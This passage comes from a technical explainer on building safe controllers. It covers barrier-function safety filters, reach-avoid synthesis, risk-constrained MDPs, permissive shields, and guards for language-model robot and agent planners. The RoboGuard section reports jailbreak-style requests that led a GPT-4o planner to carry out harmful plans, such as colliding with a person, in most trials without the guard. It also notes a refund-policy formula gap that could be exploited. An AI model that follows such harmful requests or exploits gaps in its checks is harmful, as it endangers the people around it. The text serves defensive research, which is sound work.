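Let u be the drone's acceleration, with negative values for braking. The distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate u, so

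dh/dt = −v − (v/a) · u = −4 − 2u

The barrier condition becomes −4 − 2u ≥ −6α, or u ≤ 3α − 2. With α = 1, the drone may accelerate at up to 1 m/s². With α = 0.5, it must brake at 0.5 m/s² or more. Ames and colleagues note that earlier work required dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere, which is too restrictive inside the safe region. Here that requirement would force the drone to brake fully whenever it flew towards the wall, however far away the wall was.

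The controller then changes the planner's command as little as possible. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) states the standard form of this problem, in which the controller solves

minimise ‖u − u_plan‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh and the limits of the motors and brakes

This is a quadratic program, because it minimises a squared distance under linear conditions. The barrier condition is linear in the command u whenever the equations of motion are, even if those equations are not linear in the state. Computers can solve such programs fast enough to run one at every control step. With a single command and α = 1, for example, the controller reduces a planned acceleration of 2 m/s² to 1 m/s² but leaves one of 0.5 m/s² unchanged. Control engineers call such a controller a safety filter.

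The choice of α decides how early the filter intervenes. The last column gives the distance at which it starts to slow a drone that cruises towards the wall at 4 m/s:

| α (per second) | Highest acceleration allowed at 10 m | Slowing begins at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 m/s² | 12 m |
| 1 | 1 m/s² | 8 m |
| 2 | 4 m/s² | 6 m |
| 4 | 10 m/s² | 5 m |

As α grows, the distance approaches the boundary at 4 metres, and the filter becomes the most permissive controller. In theory the drone is equally safe in every row. A large α gives the planner more freedom but makes the drone brake later and harder, with less room for delays. A drone that cruises up to the boundary and starts braking a tenth of a second late hits the wall at about 1.3 m/s. A small α makes the drone slower but gives some protection against such errors.

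### Choosing a barrier function that works

The guarantee requires a function h for which some available command always satisfies the condition. The plain distance, h = d, doesn't work because its rate of change, −v, doesn't include the acceleration. With α = 1 and the drone at 4 m/s, the condition holds at 10 metres whatever the drone does, but at 3.9 metres no command can satisfy it, and by then the drone can't stop in time. The designer has to choose a barrier function that accounts for momentum or use a higher-order version that also constrains further derivatives of h.

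With the better function, full braking always satisfies the condition, because dh/dt is then zero. But if the designer assumed braking of 2 m/s² and the brakes can deliver only 1.5 m/s², the filter would need harder braking than is available close to the boundary, and the quadratic program would have no solution. Two obstacles can also leave the program without a solution if avoiding one means steering towards the other.

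Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, show how to rule this out in advance for systems with linear dynamics and linear safety limits. They describe explicitly the states in which the program has a solution, and give tests that certify that it has one throughout a region. They also identify conflicts that no choice of α can remove, so a designer can find out before the mission whether to adjust α or change the limits. Their examples are an aircraft and a double integrator (an object whose acceleration is the command, like the drone in front of the wall).

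### Planning with a simple model

A planner that compares many routes can't afford a detailed model of the vehicle. Planner-tracker synthesis lets it use a simple model and computes how far the real vehicle can stray from the plan. Schweidel, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Safe-by-Design Planner-Tracker Synthesis*, describe the method in these steps:

1. Choose a simple model for the planner and a detailed one for the vehicle, and define the tracking error as the difference between their states.
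2. Before the mission, compute a tracking controller together with a bounded set of errors that the vehicle can't leave, as long as the planner keeps its own commands within stated limits.
3. Add this bound to the planner's constraints, for example by enlarging every obstacle. If the result still violates the vehicle's constraints, tighten the planner's limits and repeat the second step.

The bounded set is an invariant set for the error. To find one, the researchers look for a function V of the error and a level γ such that V decreases whenever it equals γ, for every plan within the limits and every disturbance. An error that starts in the set V ≤ γ therefore stays there. They restrict V and the controller to polynomials so that a computer can prove the required inequalities by writing expressions as sums of squares, which are never negative.

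The planner updates its commands only at intervals, and each update makes the error jump. If the plan calls for a higher speed, for example, the vehicle is immediately too slow. The error set therefore has to shrink enough between updates to leave room for the next jump. This limits how much the planner may change its commands at each update.

In the main example, a car drives past four round obstacles to a target. The planner's model has three variables, for position and heading, and lets the planner set speed and turn rate directly. The vehicle's model has six variables and includes the tyre forces. Computing the tracking controller and the set of errors took 36 seconds on a laptop. The car stays within 1.07 metres of the plan along the planned direction of travel and within 1.44 metres to the side. The heading may be off by up to 1.05 radians (60 degrees), which suggests that the bound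 is loose.

Schweidel and colleagues enlarge each obstacle from a radius of 3 metres to 4.44. This more than doubles the area closed to the planner and shrinks the narrowest gap between two obstacles from 11.7 metres to 8.8. The planner still has plenty of room in this example, but it could no longer use any gap that was originally narrower than 2.9 metres. It also loses agility, because it may change the speed by at most 0.075 m/s every 0.1 seconds, which limits its acceleration to 0.75 m/s².

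The extra 1.44 metres may not be quite enough, because it is only the largest error to the side, though Schweidel and colleagues call it the largest position error. If the car were also 1.07 metres off along its path at the same moment, it would be 1.79 metres from the planned point. The error set is rounder than the box formed by these two limits and may exclude that combination, but Schweidel and colleagues don't check whether it does.

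The researchers list other gaps. The error bound doesn't cover the approximations introduced by planning in discrete time steps and replacing sines and cosines with polynomials. The researchers also don't prove that the planner will always find a further plan that meets its constraints. In the simulation they report, the car avoided every obstacle and reached the target.

### When staying safe gets in the way of arriving

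A safety filter guarantees that the vehicle stays in the safe region, but it can also keep the vehicle from a target it would otherwise reach. Suppose the planner always commands the drone to fly straight towards its target, and a round pillar is centred on that path. As the drone approaches the pillar, the filter removes more and more of its forward speed. The planner commands no sideways movement, so the drone comes to rest in front of the pillar. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies this problem for planners that, without a filter, would bring the system to its target from any starting point. With the filter, the system can settle at an undesired resting point, circle forever or move away without limit.

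Ames and colleagues handle the conflict between safety and reaching the goal inside the quadratic program. They add a second condition, based on a control Lyapunov function, which requires a measure of the distance from the goal to shrink. The program can violate this condition with a penalty, but it must always satisfy the barrier condition. For example, if a driver sets adaptive cruise control to a speed higher than that of the car ahead, the driver's car gives up the set speed to keep its distance.

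This makes the priority clear, but it doesn't guarantee arrival. A reach-avoid controller must guarantee both arrival and safety on the way. *Reach-avoid Controllers Synthesis for Safety Critical Systems* (Xue, 2023) gives three sets of conditions for such a controller, from strict to loose. The strictest requires dh/dt ≥ λh outside the target, with λ > 0, so the system must keep moving away from the safety boundary until it arrives.

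In one of Xue's examples, the strict condition rules out every controller, even though the system drifts straight to the target from any safe starting point if the controller does nothing. The safe region is a disc of radius 1, with h = 1 − x² − y², and the target is a small disc around the point (0.3, 0). The centre of the safe region is its safest point, with h = 1, but h is at most 0.96 in the target. A system that starts at the centre therefore can't reach the target without letting h fall, which the strict condition forbids.

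Xue's second set of conditions separates safety from progress. It uses another function of the state, p, that has to keep rising:

dh/dt ≥ 0 and dp/dt ≥ h, everywhere in the safe region outside the target

The first condition keeps the system safe. The second forces it to arrive, because p can't rise forever within a bounded region. When the two conflict, Xue first computes the safe controller that changes the planner's commands least, using only the first condition. A second optimisation then keeps this controller fixed and looks for a function p and the smallest relaxation δ ≥ 0 such that

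dp/dt ≥ h − δ

If δ = 0, the controller reaches the target from every safe state. If δ is positive, Xue guarantees arrival only from starting states with h > δ, and only if part of the target also has h > δ. A vehicle that starts closer to the boundary stays safe but may never arrive. Further rounds adjust the controller and p in turn to make δ smaller without relaxing the safety condition. The strictest version instead uses a single inequality for both safety and progress, so relaxing it weakens both.

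These conditions still don't solve the example with the two discs, because they don't let h fall either. The third set solves it by applying a barrier condition only in a strip along the edge of the safe region and requiring only that p rises everywhere outside the target. In the example, p could be minus the squared distance to the centre of the target, and doing nothing then satisfies both conditions.

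### Learned safe sets and barrier functions

Neural networks can avoid the grid that limits Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. DeepReach, a method described in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, trains a network to approximate the value function, which makes systems with more than five variables manageable. But an approximation error near the boundary can make an unsafe state look safe. The learned function therefore doesn't prove safety by itself, and the paper aims to add a formal assurance.

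Other methods learn the safe set and base their proofs on it. *Provable Reach-avoid Controllers Synthesis Based on Inner-approximating Controlled Reach-avoid Sets* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2023) considers a vehicle in unknown surroundings. The vehicle measures distances with a laser scanner and trains a classifier to separate safe positions from unsafe ones. The training penalises calling an unsafe point safe far more heavily than the opposite mistake. The method then computes a set of states from which some sequence of commands provably reaches the target without leaving the learned safe set.

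To find this set, Ding and colleagues imagine that the vehicle chooses its commands at random. If random commands have any chance of reaching the target safely, at least one sequence of commands must do so. This leads to convex conditions, which are comparatively easy to solve. The proof covers only the steps after classification, so if the classifier has marked part of an obstacle as safe, the controller may steer the vehicle into it.

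*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) presents an exact filter and a learned approximation of it. The method starts with a convex invariant set, which existing methods can compute well, and measures how much the set would have to shrink or grow for its boundary to pass through the current state. It builds a barrier function from this number, so the designer doesn't have to invent one. As with α for the drone, a single parameter sets how strongly the filter intervenes.

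If disturbances stay within a known bound, the exact filter provably keeps the system within its constraints and guides it back towards the invariant set if it has left. The learned version is faster and is meant for systems that can't solve the quadratic program in time, but Wabersich and colleagues claim the guarantee only for the exact filter.

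## How much performance does a safety constraint cost, and how can the cost be reduced?

The performance cost of a safety constraint is the best value any planner could achieve without the constraint, minus the best value any planner could achieve with it. The value is whatever the planner tries to maximise, such as the number of photos taken. A better controller can't remove this cost, because it comes from the constraint itself. A controller that forbids more than the constraint requires causes a further loss, which better synthesis can reduce.

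### The drone's trade-off curve

In the drone's one-trip mission from earlier, the battery starts full and each flight has a 0.1 probability of headwind. The planner maximizes the average number of photos, and photos count even if the drone is lost, because it transmits them immediately. Without risk, the drone can take two photos after a calm outward flight and one after a headwind, for an average of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9 photos.

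The extra photo again leaves only 1 unit of battery for the flight home, which is too little in a headwind. A drone that keeps taking photos until its battery is empty is certainly lost, but it gets 4 photos after a calm flight and 3 after a headwind. The most any planner can get on average is therefore 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.9 photos.

| What the drone does | Expected photos | Probability of loss | Performance cost of a limit at this risk |
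|---|---|---|---|
| Always leaves with 2 units | 1.9 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Takes one extra photo, only after a headwind | 2.0 | 0.01 | 1.9 |
| Takes one extra photo, only after a calm flight | 2.8 | 0.09 | 1.1 |
| Always takes one extra photo | 2.9 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| Empties the battery | 3.9 | 1 | 0 |

If the drone may choose at random, it can also achieve any trade-off on the straight lines between these points. Up to a risk of 0.10, each additional percentage point of risk adds 0.1 photos. Above 0.10, each adds only about 0.011, so the operator has little reason to set the safety threshold higher.

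The operator could instead set a penalty of L photos, subtracted from the score whenever the drone is lost. The extra photo then adds 1 to the score and subtracts 0.1 × L on average. The best planner always takes it if L is between about 1.1 and 10, and never takes it if L is above 10. At L = 10, taking and skipping the photo give the same average score, so no penalty makes the planner choose a risk of exactly 0.05. An operator who wants a particular level of risk has to state it as a constraint.

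### The best policy within a risk limit

In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises its return while keeping its expected total cost within a budget (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*). If losing the drone costs 1 and everything else costs 0, the expected total cost is the probability of losing the drone, and the budget is the safety threshold ν.

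At a threshold of 0.05, the best rule that involves no chance takes the extra photo only after a headwind, which gives 2.0 photos. A randomised policy gives 2.4, and a linear program finds it. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times that the drone takes action a in state s during the trip. Let g(s, a) be the photos gained, c(s, a) the probability that the action loses the drone immediately, and μ(s) 1 for the starting state and 0 for all others. The program is:

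maximise Σ g(s, a) · x(s, a), summed over all s and a

subject to

Σ x(s, a) over all a = μ(s) + Σ P(s′, a′, s) · x(s′, a′) over all s′ and a′, for every state s in which the trip is still going on

Σ c(s, a) · x(s, a) ≤ ν, summed over all s and a

x(s, a) ≥ 0

The first constraint is bookkeeping: the drone must leave each state as often as it enters it. The second is the risk limit. The sums are finite because every trip ends. For a task that never ends, designers usually discount later steps. The solution at ν = 0.05 is:

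| Charge at the site | Photos taken, x | Flights home, x |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The photos add up to 2.4. Only the flights with 1 unit left are dangerous, and they contribute 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 to the risk. Dividing each x by its row total gives the policy. With 2 units left, the drone chooses between its two options with equal probability, and elsewhere its action is fixed. Unlike the rule that yields 2.0 photos, this policy doesn't require any memory of the outward flight.

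Taking the extra photo on every second trip would give the same average, but half the trips would carry a risk of 0.10. If the limit applies to the risk of each trip, assessed at take-off, only the coin toss satisfies it.

Oh and colleagues object to such budgets in safety-critical systems, because the average can stay within the budget even when some runs end in catastrophe. They require the probability of failure to be exactly zero. Under that requirement, the drone takes 1.9 photos.

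### Leaving the planner a choice

The linear program returns one policy for one goal. If the operator later decides that a photo in fog is worthless, the policy still takes it. To cope with such changes, or with an action that becomes unavailable during the mission, Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015), in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, compute a multi-strategy, which gives the planner a set of allowed actions in each state. A multi-strategy is sound if every planner that chooses only allowed actions meets the requirement, whatever the environment does.

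The designer assigns a penalty for forbidding each action, and synthesis searches for the sound multi-strategy with the lowest total penalty. The total can be static, which sums the penalties over all states, or dynamic, which weights them by how often the planner would reach those states in the worst case. Forbidding an action in a state the drone rarely reaches therefore adds little to the dynamic total.

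In the paper's small example, a robot moves between four locations while a second robot may get in its way. The expected number of moves to the target must be at most 5. Going south and then east takes 3.5 moves on average, and going east and then south takes 5, so the multi-strategy can allow either first move. It has to forbid one action, going back north from the southern location, which gives it a penalty of 1. With a limit of 16 moves, it doesn't have to forbid anything.

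Forbidding "north" only some of the time lowers the penalty to 0.7. A randomised multi-strategy draws the menu by lot, and here the menu contains only "east" with probability 0.7 and both actions with probability 0.3. (The published text has "north" alone in the first menu, which must be a slip. A planner could then always go north, and if that were acceptable, a menu that always offers both would be sound too.)

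Random menus can permit more than fixed ones, as the drone example shows. At a risk threshold of 0.05, a fixed menu that depends only on the charge has to forbid the photo at 2 units, but a random menu can offer it half the time. Even a planner that takes every photo offered then flies home with 1 unit on at most half its trips, which keeps the risk at 0.05. This works only if the menu is drawn once per trip. If the drone could hover without using charge until the menu offered the photo, the multi-strategy would have to restrict hovering as well.

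Random menus also change the earlier result that no most permissive controller exists for a requirement such as "the drone eventually takes off". If a menu forbids waiting with any fixed positive probability at each step, even one in a billion, the drone eventually takes off with probability 1. The designer can therefore bring the static penalty as close to 0 as they like, but can't reach 0, because a menu that always allows waiting lets the drone wait forever. Dräger and colleagues use an example of this form to prove that a best randomised multi-strategy need not exist.

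Menus are also harder to compute than single policies. Algorithms can solve a linear program in polynomial time, but finding the best multi-strategy is NP-hard in every version that Dräger and colleagues consider. For fixed menus they use a mixed-integer program. A variable y(s, a) is 1 if the menu in state s includes action a and 0 if not, and v(s) stands for the lowest total reward that a planner obeying the menus could end up with. For every action in the controller's states, the program requires

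v(s) ≤ r(s, a) + Σ P(s, a, s′) · v(s′) + (1 − y(s, a))

where r(s, a) is the action's reward and the scale of the rewards keeps every v below 1. If the menu includes the action, the last term is 0 and v(s) can't exceed what that action yields. If it doesn't, the last term is 1 and the inequality has no effect. The program minimises the penalties while v at the start stays above the required reward and each menu has at least one action. (Further constraints deal with loops that earn no reward.) The solver finds a series of sound multi-strategies, each more permissive than the last, so a designer who is short of time can stop it early.

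If the goal is fixed and known, the single policy is better. A menu of allowed actions suits a planner that is still learning or may be replaced. But because the menu has to be safe for the worst planner that obeys it, it will sometimes restrict a planner that was already safe, as the impossibility theorem for probabilistic shields shows.

### What an over-strict controller adds

When the requirement is zero risk, a controller need not reduce performance any further than the requirement itself does. Oh and colleagues prove this for what they call a perfect safety filter, the most permissive controller of a safety game, used as a post-shield.

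The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. A safe policy passes through the filter unchanged, so its return stays the same. Any other policy, once filtered, behaves like some safe policy. The best return with the filter therefore equals the best return of any safe policy. A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges with the filter, and never leaves the safe set while learning.

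Even with a perfect filter, the safety requirement reduces the drone's photos from 3.9 to 1.9. Oh and colleagues' conclusion that the trade-off between safety and performance "is not inherent" is therefore right only about the filter. The theorem also applies only to the end of learning, not to how long learning takes. It assumes that the rewards and probabilities don't change over time, that training starts in the safe set, and that the agent keeps the same filter after training. An agent that learned without the filter may keep attempting actions that the filter overrides.

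Oh and colleagues report that filtered agents committed no violations while training on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks with hazards, and that their final performance was as good as or better than that of unfiltered agents. An unfiltered agent could in principle do whatever a filtered one does, so when the filtered agent performed better, the unfiltered one had not found its best policy.

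Real controllers are seldom perfect in this sense. The car in the previous section could no longer use gaps narrower than 2.9 metres, partly because of the safety constraint and partly because its error bound was loose. The loss can be much larger when several agents share a space and can't communicate. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, give each agent its own shield, which can use only what that agent sees. If two agents stand next to the same free cell, either can safely enter it but not both, so the shields must be built in advance to let only one of them enter. For each situation, the method looks for the largest sets of individual actions that are safe in every combination.

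Yang and Yoshida compared two shields. The strict one uses a single rule for all situations, "the next state must be safe", and often leaves the agents no option except to stay where they are. The permissive one has a separate branch for each combination of observations, so what is dangerous in one situation doesn't rule out moves in another. They tested both with agents that choose at random among their allowed moves. These are the results on a 4×4 grid with nine obstacles, as shares of runs:

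| Agents | How far they see | Shield | Collision | Shield failure | All reach their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | None | 0.727 | 0 | 0.273 |
| 2 | 2 cells | Strict | 0 | 0 | 0.051 |
| 2 | 2 cells | Permissive | 0 | 0 | 0.929 |
| 2 | 0 cells | Permissive | 0 | 0.325 | 0.295 |
| 3 | – | None | 0.969 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 2 cells | Strict | 0 | 0 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 2 cells | Permissive | 0 | 0.022 | 0.533 |
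| 3 | 1 cell | Permissive | 0 | 0.414 | 0.256 |

With two agents that see two cells, both shields prevent every collision, but success differs by a factor of 18. Both enforce the same requirement, so the difference is due entirely to how strict the controller is. On a 3×3 grid, agents trained with the strict shield did only slightly better than random ones, because they could hardly move.

The permissive shield sometimes fails, meaning that it can't offer the agent any action that is guaranteed to be safe. With blind agents, this happened in about a third of the runs. The table lists these runs separately from collisions, but a real robot would still have to do something when the shield fails.

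A hand-written safety rule can be both slow and risky. In *Strategy Synthesis for Autonomous Agents using PRISM*, Giaquinta, Hoffmann and colleagues modelled a drone that searches a 7×4 grid for two objects and carries them to a depot. The original controller sent the drone to recharge whenever its battery fell below a fixed level. They left open when to recharge and used PRISM, a tool that analyses probabilistic models, to compute the strategy with the shortest expected mission. Under that strategy, the drone recharges when it happens to be near base.

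In the first of six layouts, the expected mission time fell from 285.8 to 138.0, and the probability of success rose from 0.949 to 0.975. Across all six, missions became 39% to 60% shorter, and the probability of success rose by about 2 percentage points. The original rule was therefore far from the trade-off curve. But part of the gain may not carry over to a real search, because each model includes the objects' positions, so the strategy can time its recharging to fit them.

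### When the planner is a person

If a person steers the robot, the loss to keep small is the change to that person's choices. Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu (2016), in *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees*, blend the person's commands with those of an automatic strategy. In state s the robot takes action a with probability

b(s) · h(s, a) + (1 − b(s)) · m(s, a)

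where h describes how the person tends to act, m is the automatic strategy, and b(s) is the confidence placed in the person. Synthesis looks for the m that makes the blend safe enough and keeps the largest change to any of the person's probabilities as small as possible.

Blending a person's strategy with an automatic one makes risky choices less frequent but doesn't rule them out, so it fails if b, the weight on the person's strategy, is too high. In one example model, the person picks each of two actions half the time and reaches the bad state with probability 0.25. To keep that probability within a limit of 0.21, the blend must choose the riskier action at most about 29% of the time. If b is above 0.582, the blend exceeds that share even when the automatic strategy never picks the riskier action.

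In the experiment, five participants steered a simulated wheelchair across an 8×8 grid to a target while a robot vacuum cleaner moved around. The requirement was to arrive without a crash with probability at least 0.7. For one participant, the researchers report these values, computed on a model with 2,304 states:

| Strategy | Probability of arriving safely |
|---|---|
| The person's own | 0.546 |
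| Blended | 0.747 |
| Automatic | 0.906 |

The blend changes the person's probability of choosing an action by at most 0.27 in any state. Handing control to the automatic strategy would be even safer, but would leave the person with no control. The method uses an approximation to handle models of this size, so a smaller change might have been enough.

The guarantee also depends on the estimate of how the person acts. The researchers calculate that 265 recorded commands keep the error in the estimated probability of success below 0.1, with 99% confidence. The blended strategy exceeds the threshold by only 0.047, so an error below 0.1 could still be larger than that margin.

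### When a shield raises the reward

A shield can't improve on the best unconstrained planner, which could take the same safe actions without it. A shield raises the reward only when the planner falls short of that best one, usually because it is still learning. Yang and Yoshida's random agents are an extreme case. The permissive shield raised the success rate of two such agents from 27% to 93%, because a collision counts as a failed run and an agent that avoids collisions has longer to come across its target. A planner that already avoided most collisions would have gained less.

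The drone example shows how much a shield can improve performance over a long mission. Suppose the operator plans 100 trips, each starting on a full battery, and does not replace the drone if it is lost. A shortsighted planner that takes one extra photo on every trip loses the drone after 10 trips on average and collects about 29 photos. With a shield that allows no risk, the same planner collects 190 photos.

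The best unconstrained planner would collect about 193 photos. It takes no extra photos until the last four trips, because a 10% chance of losing the drone lowers the expected total by more than one photo as long as more than 10 photos lie ahead. The zero-risk requirement therefore reduces the total by about 3 photos out of 193, compared with 2 out of 3.9 for a single trip. Safety constraints reduce performance proportionally less when failure would end a long stretch of useful work than when the agent has little work left.

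Experiments with learning agents are consistent with this. In Pranger and Könighofer's lava world, the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for slipping into the lava. Agents with a shield reached a high reward early in training because they rarely slipped into the lava. In a second world, with a patrolling opponent, the agent lost 1 if it was captured and 0.01 for every step. The agent without a shield never learned to evade the opponent, and its reward stayed low throughout. The results for both worlds are averages over five runs. Because the reward in both worlds includes the penalty for failure, these experiments can't show how a shield affects an objective that ignores safety.

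The same shield can also block a route that would earn more reward. In the lava world it forces the agent to keep a minimum distance from the lava. Falling in lowers the reward by 2, the penalty plus the missed reward for the goal, so avoiding a 1% risk of falling in raises the expected reward by 0.02. If each step lowers the reward by 0.01 there too, a detour of more than two steps would lower the expected reward. In general, a detour raises the expected reward if the risk it avoids, multiplied by the reward a failure would lose, is greater than the reward lost by taking the detour. A shield with a fixed limit on risk doesn't make this comparison, so it blocks a route beside the lava whether the alternative is one step longer or twenty.

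### When the requirements cannot all be met

Sometimes no controller meets every requirement, and ordinary synthesis then returns none. In their 2026 review, Tumova and colleagues list several ways to handle this. The designer can revise the specification, add assumptions about the environment, give the robot new abilities, or look for the behaviour that violates the specification least.

Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013), in *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, plan for requirements that cannot all be met. They write each requirement as a temporal logic formula with a reward, and their algorithm finds the behaviour that maximises the total reward of the satisfied formulas. It does this in a single synthesis, whereas trying every subset of n formulas would take up to 2ⁿ attempts. The method assumes that every action has exactly one possible result.

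Suppose a parked car blocks an autonomous car's lane, and the rewards are 4 for never colliding, 2 for reaching the destination and 1 for always staying in the lane. Waiting forever earns 4 + 1 = 5 and overtaking earns 4 + 2 = 6, so the autonomous car overtakes. Each reward is larger than the sum of all the smaller ones, so that several minor rules can't outweigh a major one.

A total of this kind counts each rule as either satisfied or violated. Once the car has left its lane, it permanently loses the reward for staying there and gains nothing by returning. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) instead minimises a graded measure, the level of unsafety. The method ran on a real golf cart, which overtook a stalled vehicle and then returned to its lane. Without the road rules, the best path would have cut through the oncoming lane to the goal.

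*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) describes a general form for such priorities. Each rule is a function that measures how badly a behaviour violates it, with 0 for no violation, and a rulebook ranks the rules. If all rules have equal rank, the rulebook is a weighted sum. If they form a strict order, a lower rule matters only between behaviours that tie on all the higher ones. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues combine the two, with ranked levels and a weight for each rule. Comfort or efficiency can also be a rule, so the planner's own objective can be included as the lowest-ranked one.

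To find a behaviour that respects the ranking, *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) first tries to satisfy every rule. If that is impossible, it gives up one set of rules at a time, starting with the set whose violation matters least, until the control problem has a solution. With N priority classes there can be 2^N sets to try, or 1,024 for ten classes.

A strict order of rules has a drawback when violations are a matter of degree. If the top rule is to minimise the risk of losing the drone, even the smallest chance of motor failure keeps it at base, as it did with the classical shield. The designer can avoid this by counting only the risk above the safety threshold as a violation. All policies within the threshold then satisfy the first rule equally, so the best of them is the one that takes the most photos, and the problem is once again a constrained MDP.

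## Can such a controller be built around a language-model planner?

A shield needs to know only which action the planner proposes next, not how the planner chose it, so it can check a language model's actions as well as a search algorithm's. But a shield is harder to build for a language model.

A language model's plan arrives as text or as tool calls, which are structured requests to run a function such as "cancel this reservation". The system has to match these to the actions in the controller's model. The planner can also answer the same request with different plans, and a user can word a request so that it produces plans the operator would reject. Finally, people usually write the rules in ordinary language. An airline writes its cancellation policy for its staff, and a rule such as "do not harm anyone" doesn't specify which rooms or objects a robot has to avoid.

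### Rules that depend on the robot's surroundings

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, describe RoboGuard, a controller for robots that take their plans from a language model. It works in five steps:

1. Before the mission, the designer writes safety rules in ordinary language and describes the robot's functions, such as goto(destination).
2. During the mission, the robot builds a map in the form of a graph. The nodes are regions it can enter and objects it has seen. The edges show which regions connect and from which region the robot can reach an object.
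3. A second language model reads the rules, the functions and the map. It reasons step by step about what each rule means in these surroundings and writes the result in linear temporal logic. It never sees the user's request, so a misleading request can't influence it directly.
4. RoboGuard joins the formulas with "and" and turns them into an automaton.
5. It translates the plan into the same basic statements that the formulas use and runs the automaton on them. If the automaton ends in an accepting state, the robot carries out the plan. Otherwise the algorithm returns the safety specification in place of the plan.

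Suppose the robot can only move, and its map has two regions. The basic statements are then goto(region_1) and goto(region_2). If region 2 contains a hazard, the rule "avoid hazardous areas" becomes G ¬goto(region_2). A plan to visit region 1, then region 2, then region 1 breaks this rule at its second step, and the automaton can't return to an accepting state afterwards.

The rules change as the map grows. In one test, a user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. There was no person on the map yet, so RoboGuard allowed the robot to explore. Once the robot had seen someone, the second model wrote a rule that kept the robot away from that person.

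Ravichandran and colleagues write that their last stage, "control synthesis", follows the proposed plan as far as safety allows, but their published algorithm either accepts the whole plan or falls back to the safety specification. It is a simplified version of the least-violating synthesis described in the previous section. If one step of a ten-step plan is forbidden, the algorithm also discards the nine harmless steps. The fallback is a formula rather than a list of actions. Many behaviours satisfy it, usually including standing still, and the algorithm doesn't choose among them.

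Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the result is always safe, whatever the planner proposes, but "safe" here means satisfying the formulas that the second model wrote. If those formulas don't account for a hammer's use as a weapon, the automaton will allow a plan to fetch one for an attacker, and the theorem will still hold. They acknowledge that safety depends on how well the inferred rules match what the designer meant.

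### How well RoboGuard worked

The tests used three rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. The researchers chose seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as blocking an emergency exit, and worded each in ten ways. Testing each wording in three types of simulated environment gave 210 trials for each way of prompting the robot.

| Requests | Harmful plans carried out without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
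|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Requests worded to get past the planner's own safeguards | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| The same, worded with access to RoboGuard's rules and map | – | 5.2% |

On a real robot, the misleading requests worked every time without RoboGuard and never with it, in 35 attempts. The planner completed all its safe tasks with and without RoboGuard, in simulation and on the real robot. However, there were only ten safe tasks, which involved finding objects and inspecting harmless areas, so they don't measure how often RoboGuard would reject a useful plan that comes close to breaking a rule.

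The automaton enforces whatever formulas it receives, so the remaining failures came from the formulas. The second model missed rules that involved complicated timing or subtle meanings. In simulated office buildings, 4.3% of the misleading requests succeeded when this model reasoned step by step, compared with 12.8% when it didn't. When the researchers made the model's output more random, the success rate without reasoning rose to 25.7%, while the rate with reasoning stayed at 4.3%.

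Both the planner and the rule-writing model were versions of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and is now several generations old. A newer planner might refuse more of the harmful requests by itself, and a newer rule writer might miss fewer hazards. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a robot built today would perform, although the method would work the same way with other models.

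### Translating rules into formulas

A translation can fail by producing an ungrammatical formula, which a computer detects at once, or a grammatical one with the wrong meaning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports results from a benchmark in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a standard language for such problems. Its output was grammatical in 96.1% of cases but had the right meaning in only 24.8%. The best model trained specifically for the task got the meaning right in 34.2%.

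These numbers don't measure how well models translate safety rules. A planning problem lists every object and the complete goal, so there is more to get wrong than in a safety rule such as "check the customer's identity first". For temporal logic, Dantas and colleagues find that leading models write grammatical formulas more than 90% of the time, but that no study has brought errors of meaning below 10% for open-ended tasks. They rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of the field's nine main claims.

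*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains examples of errors of meaning. Its system, Agent-C, controls customer-service agents with rules about the order of tool calls. One shop policy requires the agent to confirm a customer's identity, by email address or by name and postcode, before doing anything else. The published formula lets the agent open an order only after it has looked up the customer by email and confirmed that the customer owns the order. The ownership check makes the policy more precise, but the formula omits identification by name and postcode, so it would block an agent that identified the customer that way, as the policy allows.

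Another policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. The formula accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card". It doesn't check that the card exists or belongs to the customer, although Kamath and colleagues call it "a faithful formal translation". The refund tool may make these checks, but the formula doesn't require them. Unlike the missing postcode option, which customers would soon complain about, the missing gift card check could go unnoticed until someone exploited it.

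### Checking a plan before the first tool call

RoboGuard writes its rules during the mission, when nobody can review them. An airline's policy is the same for every customer, so people can check its formulas once and reuse them. In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a language model drafts the formulas and a person compares them with the policy clause by clause. For each set of tasks, this took a few hours and produced 24 to 41 formulas.

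The formulas describe the record of tool calls. One of them covers the rule that an agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the customer hasn't already flown any part of it:

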